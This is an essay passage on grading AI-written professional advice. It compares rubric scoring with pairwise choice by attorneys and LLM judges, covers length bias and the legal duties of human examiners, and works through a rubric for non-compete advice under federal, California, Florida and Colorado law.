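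Sometimes it's also unclear whose goals count. An insurer may pay for a driver's legal defence and want to settle a claim cheaply, while the driver wants to clear his name in court. Under the model rule, the client decides whether to settle. Connecticut's version, as the American Bar Association reproduces it, treats the driver as having agreed if the insurer must cover the claim and chooses to settle, subject to the terms of the contract and the driver's right to revoke. To grade advice on that settlement, someone has to read the insurance contract and find out whether the driver has objected.

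## What human evaluators add, and where they fail too

Sending the advice on the driver's settlement to a person could mean any of three jobs. A lawyer might keep the rubric accurate, for example by adding a criterion about the driver's right to object. She might read the advice and judge its quality. Or someone might have to make a decision that binds others, as the driver does when he objects and an examiner does when she fails a candidate.

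Keeping a rubric correct requires current knowledge of the field, and judging an answer requires the skill to tell good work from bad. A model might have both, and experiments can measure how much of each it has. Making decisions also requires authority, and experiments can't establish that a model has it.

### Scoring each answer or choosing the better one

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for lawyers to judge answers. The 30 tasks came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company, and resemble work at large American law firms, such as drafting a closing checklist or answering the arguments in an opponent's brief. Legal experts wrote a separate rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it.

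Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels of quality. The researchers told it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance all at once. They generated 50 answers per level for each task.

The evaluators were 51 US attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, an attorney received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each possible pair. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

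The researchers pooled the attorneys' judgments on each task and compared the resulting order of the three levels with the intended one, using Spearman's rank correlation. For three items without ties it is

correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 4

The correlation is 1 for the right order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. Averaged over the 30 tasks, it was 0.908 for pairwise choices and 0.150 for rubric scores. A pairwise choice took a median of 1.92 minutes, compared with 4.73 for a rubric score.

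Pooling makes the attorneys look more accurate than they were individually. Only 66.9% of single pairwise choices favoured the higher-level answer, but an average of 17 attorneys compared each pair of levels on each task. If each attorney independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing correctly, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. With the rubric, the higher-level answer scored better in 54.2% of comparisons, counting ties as half, which is little better than chance. Adding attorneys doesn't improve rubric scoring if the rubric's criteria favour the wrong answers.

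The two answers earned the same points in about three quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues also examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics. Most concerned the six qualities, but mainly completeness. An answer that mentions every point but misjudges which one matters could do well on such a rubric.

### Model graders show the same pattern

The researchers then had eight language models grade answers both ways. All eight recovered the intended order better when they chose between answers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the higher-level answer won, for the attorneys and five of the models.

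| Grader | Choosing the better answer | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

A failed rubric therefore doesn't by itself show that the work needs a human evaluator. Attorneys and models did almost equally badly with these rubrics, and both did better with a different method. A developer whose rubric ranks answers wrongly should try another method or rubric before concluding that only people can grade the work.

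GPT-5.4's marks show how a rubric can go wrong. The average points it awarded rose with the answers' intended quality, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, which put the "excellent" answers last. Ignoring deductions raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 ranked "excellent" above "intermediate" from 37% to 83%. The penalties may have been badly set, or the "excellent" answers may have contained more mistakes, in which case the intended order is doubtful.

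In 99.3% of the pairs that attorneys compared, the higher-level answer was also the longer one, so a grader who always picked the longer answer would have beaten everyone in the table. The table therefore doesn't prove that Claude Opus 4.8 judges legal work better than lawyers.

To find out how much length mattered to the attorneys, the researchers took 300 of their earlier comparisons, kept the "excellent" answer and regenerated the weaker one so that it was longer. Twelve attorneys compared these new pairs. Their preference for the "excellent" answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the effect of length is half the drop:

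(70.3 − 43.7) ÷ 2 = 13.3 percentage points

The original preference was 20.3 points above chance, so length accounts for about 66% of it. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval about 44% to 94%), and longer answers may contain more useful analysis, so this may not all be bias. Only attorneys took this test, so the models' higher scores may come from better judgement or from a stronger preference for longer answers.

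JudgmentBench has other limits. Its quality levels came from prompting one model, and all six qualities rose or fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap between the methods on answers with mixed qualities, but attorneys didn't grade those answers. The study also used only one set of rubrics. Attorneys with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher-level answer 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior attorneys may have judged less carefully or may not have valued what the prompt produced.

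Evidence from real exams, however, shows that rubrics don't always fail on legal work. *SoK* describes a study of 205 student scripts from four American law-school finals, in which GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used a compressed version of the professor's own rubric. Pairwise comparison with the rubric did no better. The rubric had an advantage, since the professor who wrote it also gave the grades used to judge GPT-5.

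Pairwise choice also leaves the evaluator to deal with rule-instability. An attorney who knows about last week's ruling can take it into account even though no criterion mentions it. But her choice doesn't record which law she applied, and if the task doesn't say whether the client wants speed or certainty, she chooses by her own priorities. At two minutes per choice, she has little time to check whether a statute has changed.

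### Keeping the rubric right

A model can do much of the drafting, as the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench showed. The harder part is deciding what a sample solution leaves open. According to *SoK*, a sample solution to a law exam doesn't specify which steps earn which points, what candidates can manage under exam conditions, or which errors weigh most. *SoK* recommends that a drafting model label each criterion by origin, so the examiner can see which criteria restate the solution and which contain an assumption she must confirm.

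Expert review can also miss a rubric's faults. PRBench's reviewers approved nearly all of its criteria, but they judged each one separately. Ten criteria can each be correct and still reward the wrong answer when combined, because they give too much weight to completeness or omit the point that decides the case. Reviewers had also checked the rubrics in JudgmentBench.

A more direct check is to ask several practitioners to choose between pairs of answers and see whether scoring with the rubric produces the same winners. If it doesn't, someone has to find out why, since the rubric may lack a criterion or the practitioners may have favoured the longer answer. Yang and colleagues released their answers and judgments partly so that other researchers can test new rubrics this way.

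### Where judges and experts part

Grades diverged in a Polish study even though the criteria were official. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik each wrote a judgment under the human candidates' time limit, and the researchers submitted the judgments uncorrected. The exam's committee graded them by its usual standards.

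GPT-4o graded the same judgments on eight criteria taken from the committee's documents. The use of legal provisions and the analysis of the facts counted for 30 points each, the construction of the judgment for 20, the wording of the ruling for 10, and language and style for 10. GPT-4o gave the judgments 85 to 90 points, while the committee gave them 8 to 37.

Under these weights, a judgment that earned nothing for its use of the law could still collect 70 points for everything else. Since the committee gave no more than 37, it must have found faults under several criteria or let a fundamental error count against the whole judgment. GPT-4o did neither. Karp and colleagues list invented material, wrong citations and weak argument among the models' failings. A rule that fails any judgment with a fundamental error might have helped, but *SoK* points out that nobody tested one, and GPT-4o would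 still have had to notice the error.

All three judgments concern one case, and GPT-4o is now an old model to use as a judge. The committee also graded the models' answers after the official exam had finished, so it may have known that no human wrote them and marked them more strictly. But strictness alone would have to account for a gap of about 50 points or more.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The experts and GPT-4 chose between answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo to 25 questions in each field.

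| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with members of the public | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4 agreed more with lay people than with either profession. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. With 25 questions per field, the improvement from the expert instruction may amount to one question, so it is weak evidence that such instructions work.

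In the written explanations, one psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the reader a likely diagnosis based on a couple of nonspecific symptoms. Dietitians objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates. GPT-4's explanations often omitted such problems and cited detail as a strength, while the experts sometimes preferred a shorter answer because too much information might worry or confuse a client. But GPT-4 wrote its explanations after choosing, so they may not show what drove its choices. All three models are long outdated, so the percentages describe judges from 2024, not current ones.

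### How close an automated grader can come

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of work from 44 occupations, found a much smaller gap. Professionals compared unlabelled pieces of work, such as reports and spreadsheets, on 220 tasks, and OpenAI trained a model to make the same comparisons. The model agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time.

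If there were only two verdicts, both equally likely, these rates would correspond to kappas of about 0.32 for the grader and 0.42 for the experts. The conversions are rough because the experts could also call a tie, but they show that agreement is not high in either case.

A developer might accept a five-point gap for tracking progress between models, but the gap doesn't measure how serious the disagreements are. The percentages could be the same if experts differed over the layout of a slide while the grader missed a repealed statute. Karp and colleagues make a related point when they write that law calls for "always correct" and not "correct on average".

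The tasks also avoid much of the instability that makes professional grading hard. Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context in each prompt and excluded work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people. They note that working out the context often takes effort in real jobs. Their grader therefore faced few missing facts or unstated goals. Even for these tasks, they recommend expert comparison, don't provide automated results for every task, and don't regard the grader as a full substitute for experts.

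### The objection that people are just as unstable

If experts agree with each other only 71% of the time, replacing a rubric with a person may just swap one unreliable grader for another. A lawyer can rely on a repealed rule, assume her own state's law applies, take one side of a disputed question, or prefer cautious advice regardless of what the client wants. Physicians also disagree with each other on more than a fifth of HealthBench's cases.

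*SoK* describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts with a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale of 0 to 18. Studies cited in *SoK* also find that longer answers and legible handwriting get higher grades, and that markers drift towards a grade they have already seen.

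Some of this instability is easier to fix than a wrong rubric, because random differences between markers average out, whereas every judge that applies an outdated criterion repeats the same error. Exam boards also calibrate markers on common scripts and include scripts with known scores to detect markers who become stricter or more lenient. A points scheme also helps. In another German mock exam, the spread between markers was 2.94 points with one and 5.25 without. None of these measures removes a bias that the markers share, such as a preference for long answers.

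Human evaluators can also ask for missing facts, which a rubric can't do, if the grading process allows it. For example, a lawyer who doesn't know whether a tenant has a fixed-term lease could phone the tenant. This advantage depends more on how the developer organises the grading than on who does it. A lawyer who sees only a task and two answers on a screen can't phone anyone, and a developer could let an LLM judge send the tenant the same question.

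People can notice a point that nobody foresaw, as the psychologist did with the premature diagnosis. This gives them an advantage over a judge that applies criteria as written, but they don't do it reliably. *SoK* reports that a review of the largest differences between GPT-5's grades and the professors' on the American finals found mistakes by both. Having a person and a model grade independently, then examining their disagreements, would catch some errors that either would miss alone, but not an error that both make.

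Human evaluators can also be held responsible for their decisions. A lawyer who approves bad advice can lose her licence or face a lawsuit, and an examiner may have to defend a grade in court. This gives them a reason to be careful, although it doesn't ensure they are right. An LLM judge faces no such consequences, so responsibility for its verdict falls on whoever chose to rely on it.

### When the law requires a person

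German examination law makes this responsibility a personal duty. *SoK* reports that an examiner must read each script herself and evaluate it independently. Assistants may mark scripts beforehand only if the exam's procedure provides for it. If a candidate raises substantiated objections, the same examiner must personally reconsider the grade.

This rule is based on who has the authority to decide. An LLM judge that matched the best examiner on every script would still not meet it, because the examiner would not have made the decision. The rule also doesn't depend on examiners always being accurate. Courts can check whether an examiner read the script completely and correctly, applied the same standard to everyone and ignored improper considerations. The candidate gets a decision from an identifiable person who can be held to those duties.

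A model may still propose a grade, but the examiner might then approve it without much thought. *SoK* therefore recommends that she form her own view before seeing the proposal, and notes that nobody has tested whether examiners of legal work would catch a confident but wrong proposal. As with the credit scores, approving a grade without real review could also make it a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

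The duty protects candidates whose access to a profession is at stake, so it doesn't stop a developer from using an LLM to grade another model's answers in training. But authority over a client's goals works similarly. Even if a model could predict perfectly that the company would accept a four-month delay, no adviser could treat the choice as made until the company accepted it.

### Cost and finding the right evaluator

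JudgmentBench's attorneys spent about 242 hours on their judgments, excluding a few records with implausibly long times. The researchers valued this time at $48,500, using rates of $1,000 an hour for attorneys from two large firms and $125 for those recruited through the data company Snorkel AI. This isn't what the study spent, because some attorneys worked without pay. The firm attorneys contributed only about 21 of those hours but accounted for 43% of the estimated value.

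The average comes to roughly $16 and five minutes per judgment. At that rate, judging the roughly 320,000 answers in one pass through the medical prompts of *Rubrics as Rewards* would cost about $5 million and take nearly 26,000 hours. Harder work takes longer. Each comparison in GDPval took over an hour on average, and evaluating one model required nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or about 2,000 hours. People can therefore check samples and difficult cases, but they can't supply most of the rewards in a training run.

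Szymanski and colleagues suggest having LLM judges eliminate the weakest models before experts compare the rest. This saves money if the judge's mistakes are minor. But a judge like the one in the Polish study could reject a careful answer and keep three that any expert would fail. A developer should therefore have experts check some of the eliminated answers as well.

Money doesn't guarantee the right evaluator, either. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years of experience, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. These requirements help screen out unqualified people, but they don't establish that a lawyer knows the current law of a particular state. Yang and colleagues let attorneys skip tasks outside their expertise, and the skip rate ranged from zero on some litigation tasks to 22% on a summary of a credit agreement for the US securities regulator. But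 an attorney who doesn't know that another state has a different rule has no reason to skip the task.

Each extra requirement shrinks the pool of qualified evaluators. Nine of the 51 attorneys listed tax among their practice areas. If a tax question required someone licensed in a particular state, and a tenth of the group practised there, about one attorney would qualify. The pool for Polish procurement law is small from the start because the National Appeal Chamber may have no more than 100 members. With only one qualified evaluator, a developer can't average out mistakes, measure agreement, or tell that person's own view from a settled rule of the profession.

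## One task with all five sources: grading advice on a non-compete clause

Few lawyers could grade advice on non-compete clauses for every American state. In these clauses, an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Some states enforce them, others refuse to, and several have changed their rules since 2024. A short question about a clause can therefore involve all five sources of instability.

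Suppose a regional sales manager resigns to join a competitor. Her contract bars her from working for any competitor in the state for two years, and her employer asks a language model, "Can we hold her to this, and should we?" The company, the manager and the rubrics for grading the answer are invented, but the law is real and current as of early December 2026.

### The law since 2024

In April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, voted to ban non-compete clauses nationwide. Under its *Non-Compete Clause Rule* (2024), employers could not agree new clauses with workers after the effective date, and most existing clauses would become unenforceable, though those with senior executives could stay in force. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis' summary, *FTC Issues Final Rule Banning Non-Compete Agreements; Significant Enforceability Challenges Likely* (2024),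 describes these executives as having policy-making authority and earning more than about $151,000 a year. It also lists an exception for clauses agreed in the genuine sale of a business.

The ban was due to start on 4 September 2024 but never did. The FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) describes three court rulings from that summer. A federal court in Pennsylvania declined to block the ban, and one in Florida blocked it only for the company that had sued. A third, in Texas, set the ban aside, holding that the FTC had exceeded its authority. The FTC appealed, but on 5 September 2025 it voted 3–1 to drop its appeals, and on 12 February 2026 it removed the ban from the federal rulebook. Paul, Weiss' *FTC Shifts Approach to Non-Compete Enforcement* explains that the FTC still brings cases against individual employers. The manager's case, however,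 now depends mainly on state law.

California voids non-compete clauses in employment "no matter how narrowly tailored", with few exceptions, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*. Under the related *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, these clauses are void regardless of where or when the parties signed. An employer who tries to enforce a void clause commits a civil violation.

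Florida instead passed the CHOICE Act in 2025, which allows clauses of up to four years. The Florida Senate's *Covered noncompete agreements* (2025) contains the main conditions. The company must give the employee the agreement at least seven days before its offer expires and tell her in writing that she may consult a lawyer. She must acknowledge in writing that the job will give her confidential information or customer relationships. According to a guide by the law firm Jimerson Birr, *How Florida’s CHOICE Act Reshaped Non-Compete Enforcement* (2026), her salary must also exceed twice the average wage in the Florida county where the company has its main office.

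If an agreement qualifies and the company applies to a court, the court must order the employee not to work for anyone else while the clause lasts. To have the order lifted, she must prove one of three things by clear and convincing evidence, for instance that her new employer does no similar business in the area.

An agreement that doesn't qualify falls under Florida's older statute. The Florida Senate's *Valid restraints of trade or commerce* (2024) permits clauses that are "reasonable in time, area, and line of business". Under that statute, the company has to prove that it has a legitimate business interest and that the restriction is reasonably necessary to protect that interest. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), most states enforce clauses of reasonable duration and area.

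Colorado applies a stricter reasonableness test. Mayer Brown's *Recent Developments In US Noncompete Law* (2026) explains that the state generally voids non-compete clauses but allows them for highly paid workers if the clause protects trade secrets and is no broader than reasonably necessary. In *Huset v. EIS Ultimate Holding*, decided in November 2026, the Colorado Court of Appeals held that the employer must prove it has such secrets. Holland & Knight's *Noncompetes On Notice* (2026) reports that neither a list of customers invited to a holiday party nor bidding software in an Excel sheet qualified as a trade secret.

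### A rubric from June 2024

An employment lawyer might have written these eight criteria in June 2024, three months before the FTC's ban was due to take effect. The last column gives the problem with using each one in December 2026.

| | The response… | Points | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | says the company can't enforce the clause from 4 September 2024 unless the manager is a senior executive | 10 | Date: the ban never started |
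| 2 | gives the test for a senior executive | 6 | Date: the test went with the ban |
| 3 | tells the company to notify her, unless she is a senior executive, that it won't enforce the clause | 4 | Date: the duty went with the ban |
| 4 | says the clause must otherwise be reasonable in time, area and line of business | 8 | Place: wrong in California |
| 5 | says two years is a reasonable length | 6 | Disputed norm: lawyers can argue either way |
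| 6 | says her access to customer information justifies the clause | 6 | Circumstances: depends on what she knows and on her new job |
| 7 | recommends a warning letter to her and her new employer | 5 | Client's aim: may deter her but costs goodwill |
| 8 | points out that any confidentiality agreement is a separate promise, which may bind her even if the non-compete doesn't | 5 | None |

The first three criteria are worth 20 of the 50 points. The third reflects a duty described in J. J. Keller's *Federal Trade Commission takes steps to vacate noncompete rule* (2025). Employers would have had to tell affected workers that their clauses no longer applied.

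The validity period for these criteria has to depend on the date of the advice, not the day the manager leaves. An old tax rate still applies to old purchases, but the FTC's ban never applied to anyone, although it did affect what advice was correct. An adviser who said in June 2024 that the ban was due to start in September was right. A careful author would also have written "is due to" instead of "can't", since Davis Polk, another law firm, already expected the courts to put the ban on hold. Authors face the same choice of words today about Washington State, which Holland & Knight report will void nearly all non-compete clauses, including existing ones, from 30 June 2027.

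The fifth criterion is harder to write because the clause lasts exactly two years. Under Florida's older statute, courts presume that six months or less is reasonable and that more than two years is unreasonable, unless the clause protects trade secrets or formed part of a business sale. Two years falls between these presumptions, so both sides can argue about it, whereas a three-year clause would start with a presumption against it.

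The sixth involves drawing a conclusion from one fact. A manager who knows each customer's prices and renewal date can do far more damage than one who knows only their names. Her next job also matters, because the CHOICE Act lets an employee out of the clause if she will not do work similar to what she did in her last three years and will not use the old employer's confidential information or customer relationships.

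Employers also want such a clause for different reasons. One may hope to discourage the manager and her new employer without going to court, another may want an order that a judge will uphold, and a third may want to part on good terms because she might come back. A warning letter suits the employer who wants to discourage her better than the one who wants to stay on good terms.

Suppose the manager works in California and the company asks in December 2026. A correct answer says that the clause is void, that the company shouldn't threaten her, and that it should rely on her confidentiality agreement. This answer meets only the eighth criterion and scores 5/50, or 0.10. An answer copied from a 2024 guide could meet all eight and score 1.

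Updating only the federal law would barely help. Without the first three criteria, the correct answer scores 5/30, or 0.17, and the outdated one still scores 1.

### Completing the task

Before rewriting the rubric, the lawyer has to add the facts that the short question left out. A Florida version of the task might include these:

- The company asks on 1 December 2026.
- The manager works in Florida, where the company has its main office.
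- She signed the agreement on 1 October 2025, and the company met the CHOICE Act's requirements on notice and wording.
- Her base salary is $150,000, and the average wage in the company's county is $60,000.
- She knows customers' prices and renewal dates and will do the same job for the competitor.
- The company wants to keep its three largest customers until their contracts come up for renewal in June 2027. The competitor also buys from the company, so the company will not threaten or sue.

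The salary passes the test because it is more than $120,000, which is twice $60,000. The task has to specify *base* salary, since commissions and bonuses don't count. Jimerson Birr gives the example of a salesperson with a base of $95,000 and target earnings of $180,000, who may fall outside the Act. If the task said only "She earns $180,000", the judge couldn't tell which statute applies.

To make the California and Colorado versions, the lawyer moves the company and the manager to each state and replaces the facts that matter only in Florida. For Colorado, the lawyer should specify exactly what information the manager has and how the company protects it.

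### The rewritten rubric and the three tests

Each criterion now has to pass the three tests: its condition is known, its consequence is settled, and an author can write it in advance. The "Known?" column lists what the task must add to the original short question.

| | The response… | Points | Known? | Settled? | Writable? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *All states:* says no federal rule bans the clause | 5 | Add the date of the advice | Yes | Yes | LLM judge |
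| 2 | *California:* says the clause is void wherever she signed it | 10 | Add the state | Yes | Yes | LLM judge |
| 3 | *Florida:* checks the agreement against the 2025 Act's conditions and concludes that it qualifies | 10 | Add the salary, county wage, signing date and paperwork | Yes, on these facts | Yes | LLM judge |
| 4 | *Colorado:* takes a defensible position on whether the clause is broader than necessary | 10 | Add her duties and the clause's scope | No | Partly | Lawyer |
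| 5 | *Colorado:* identifies information that the company could prove is a trade secret | 8 | Add what she knows and how the company protects it | Only in part | Partly | Lawyer |
| 6 | *California:* recommends threatening or suing her over the clause | Total becomes 0 | Add the state | Yes | Yes | LLM judge |
| 7 | *All states:* recommends a lawful step that serves the company's aim | 6 | Add the aim | Yes, by the client | Partly | Client sets the aim; LLM judge checks familiar steps, lawyer checks new ones |
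| 8 | *All states:* points out that any confidentiality agreement is a separate promise | 5 | Add whether she signed one | Yes | Yes | LLM judge |

The program drops criteria for other states before it calculates the score. For California, criteria 1, 2, 7 and 8 remain, and the maximum score is 26 points. The correct answer earns all 26 if it also suggests a way to keep the customers, such as having the manager's successor visit them now. The outdated answer scores 0 because it recommends the warning letter.

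Criterion 1 is also valid only for advice from a certain period. Advice from before the Texas ruling should mention the planned ban, and advice from the year after the ruling should mention the FTC's appeal. Since September 2025, it has been enough to say that no federal ban applies.

The zero in criterion 6 applies whatever the client wants. A California company may sincerely prefer deterrence, but attempting to enforce a void clause is still unlawful. In Colorado, deterrence is an option only if the company can support its claim. The companies in *Huset* sent three demand letters and then started a federal lawsuit and an arbitration. They couldn't prove any trade secrets, and the trial court ordered them to pay a $5,000 penalty and the former employee's legal costs.

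The company's aims are specific enough for a judge to check most of the usual recommendations against them. A memo that advises suing fails, whatever its legal merits. If the company had said only that it cared about both its customers and its relationship with the competitor, the judge would need at least a range for how much weight to give each.

The Colorado version requires the most work from a human evaluator. An LLM judge can check whether the answer takes a position on the clause's scope and connects that position to the manager's duties. A lawyer has to decide whether the position is defensible, though the lawyer can list the familiar arguments in advance.

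Criterion 5 is harder to prepare for because unexpected facts can be evidence about trade secrets. In *Huset*, the trial court concluded that the employer knew it had no trade secrets, partly because the employer hadn't asked other essential employees with the same information to sign similar agreements. Few rubric authors would think to include that point. An answer that raised it would deserve credit, but it would take a lawyer to recognise why.

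The lawyer might also keep the short question as a separate task. Its rubric would give credit for asking where the manager works, when she signed and what the company hopes to achieve.

### A known date in a known state

Criterion 3 works for the manager because she signed in October 2025. If she had signed on 20 July 2025, the rubric could not specify which Florida statute applies, even though the task gives the state and the exact date.

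The first difficulty is determining when the CHOICE Act took effect. Its text sets a date of 1 July 2025, but it became law only on 3 July, without the governor's signature. A note in the official statute book gives 15 August 2025 as the effective date under the state constitution. Jimerson Birr and Mayer Brown use 1 July, while Stradley Ronon's guide, *Talent Has Gone Remote and Moved to Florida*, dates the Act to August.

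Lawyers also disagree about whether the signing date matters at all. According to Mayer Brown, the Act doesn't cover agreements from before it took effect. Jimerson Birr write that the signing date "is not the test" and that older agreements fall outside the Act because they miss conditions such as the seven-day notice. For most old agreements both readings lead to the older statute. They diverge when an early agreement happens to meet every condition:

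| Reading of the Act | Signed 10 June 2025 | Signed 20 July 2025 | Signed 1 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing date matters, Act began 1 July | Older statute | 2025 Act | 2025 Act |
| Signing date matters, Act began 15 August | Older statute | Older statute | 2025 Act |
| Signing date doesn't matter | 2025 Act | 2025 Act | 2025 Act |

The choice of statute affects most of the advice. Under the 2025 Act, the court must stop the manager from working elsewhere as soon as the company applies, and she then has to prove that the order should end. Under the older statute, the company must first justify the restriction. Mayer Brown reported in late October 2026 that no Florida court had published a decision interpreting the Act, so no published ruling settles which row applies.

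The question fails the second test only because the task combines Florida with 20 July, and adding more facts to the task won't settle it. For a Florida agreement signed in October 2025, all three readings lead to the same statute. For a manager in California, the clause is void whether she signed in June, July or October.

For this version, the lawyer should replace criterion 3. The new criterion could give credit to answers that say the point is unsettled, take a position, and explain what the company should do if a court disagrees. As in the Colorado version, a lawyer has to decide whether the position is tenable. Counting how many firms use 1 July would be a poor substitute for that judgment.

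A move to another state can cause a similar problem. Suppose the manager signed in October 2025 under a contract that expressly chooses Florida law, then moves to California before starting her new job. The CHOICE Act covers Florida companies that use such contracts, and by its terms it overrides any conflicting law. California law voids the clause wherever she signed it. Criteria 2 and 3 then both apply and reward opposite conclusions.

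Courts have begun to rule on such moves, but not yet on this one. Bloomberg Law's *California Noncompete Case Beats Georgia Choice-of-Law (Correct)* (2025) reports on a senior vice president whose contract specified Georgia law and who later moved to California. A federal appeals court ruled that her claim under California's statute didn't necessarily fall under Georgia law. That ruling doesn't settle how a court would treat Florida's claim to priority. Chambers' *Florida’s New CHOICE Act Seeks to Enhance Enforcement of Non-Competes* predicts "a slew of conflicts" between the Act and the laws of other states.

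Naming the court in the task would narrow the question, as it does for an estate with property in two countries, but "a court in Florida" may still be too vague. Jackson Lewis, an employment law firm, reports that federal courts are divided on whether to apply a weaker presumption in Florida's older statute, because some judges find it inconsistent with federal rules on injunctions. A state court and a federal court in the same city might treat the manager differently. The company is asking for advice before anyone has sued, so the answer may have to cover both courts.

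In *Huset*, a court settled a question of this kind. Colorado's 2022 amendments apply to clauses "entered into or renewed on or after" 10 August of that year, but they also forbid employers to "attempt to enforce" a void clause. Scott Huset had signed in March 2022, and his former employer tried to enforce the clause after he left in 2023. Until the ruling, lawyers could only warn clients that the new penalties might apply to older agreements. The court held that they do apply if the clause was already void under the earlier law.

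A rubric author can now turn that holding into a criterion, with a note to recheck it if the state's supreme court takes the case. The holding doesn't settle what happens to an older clause that was valid when signed but would fail the 2022 requirements. For advice on those clauses, the rubric still has to credit either position, and a lawyer has to read the argument.
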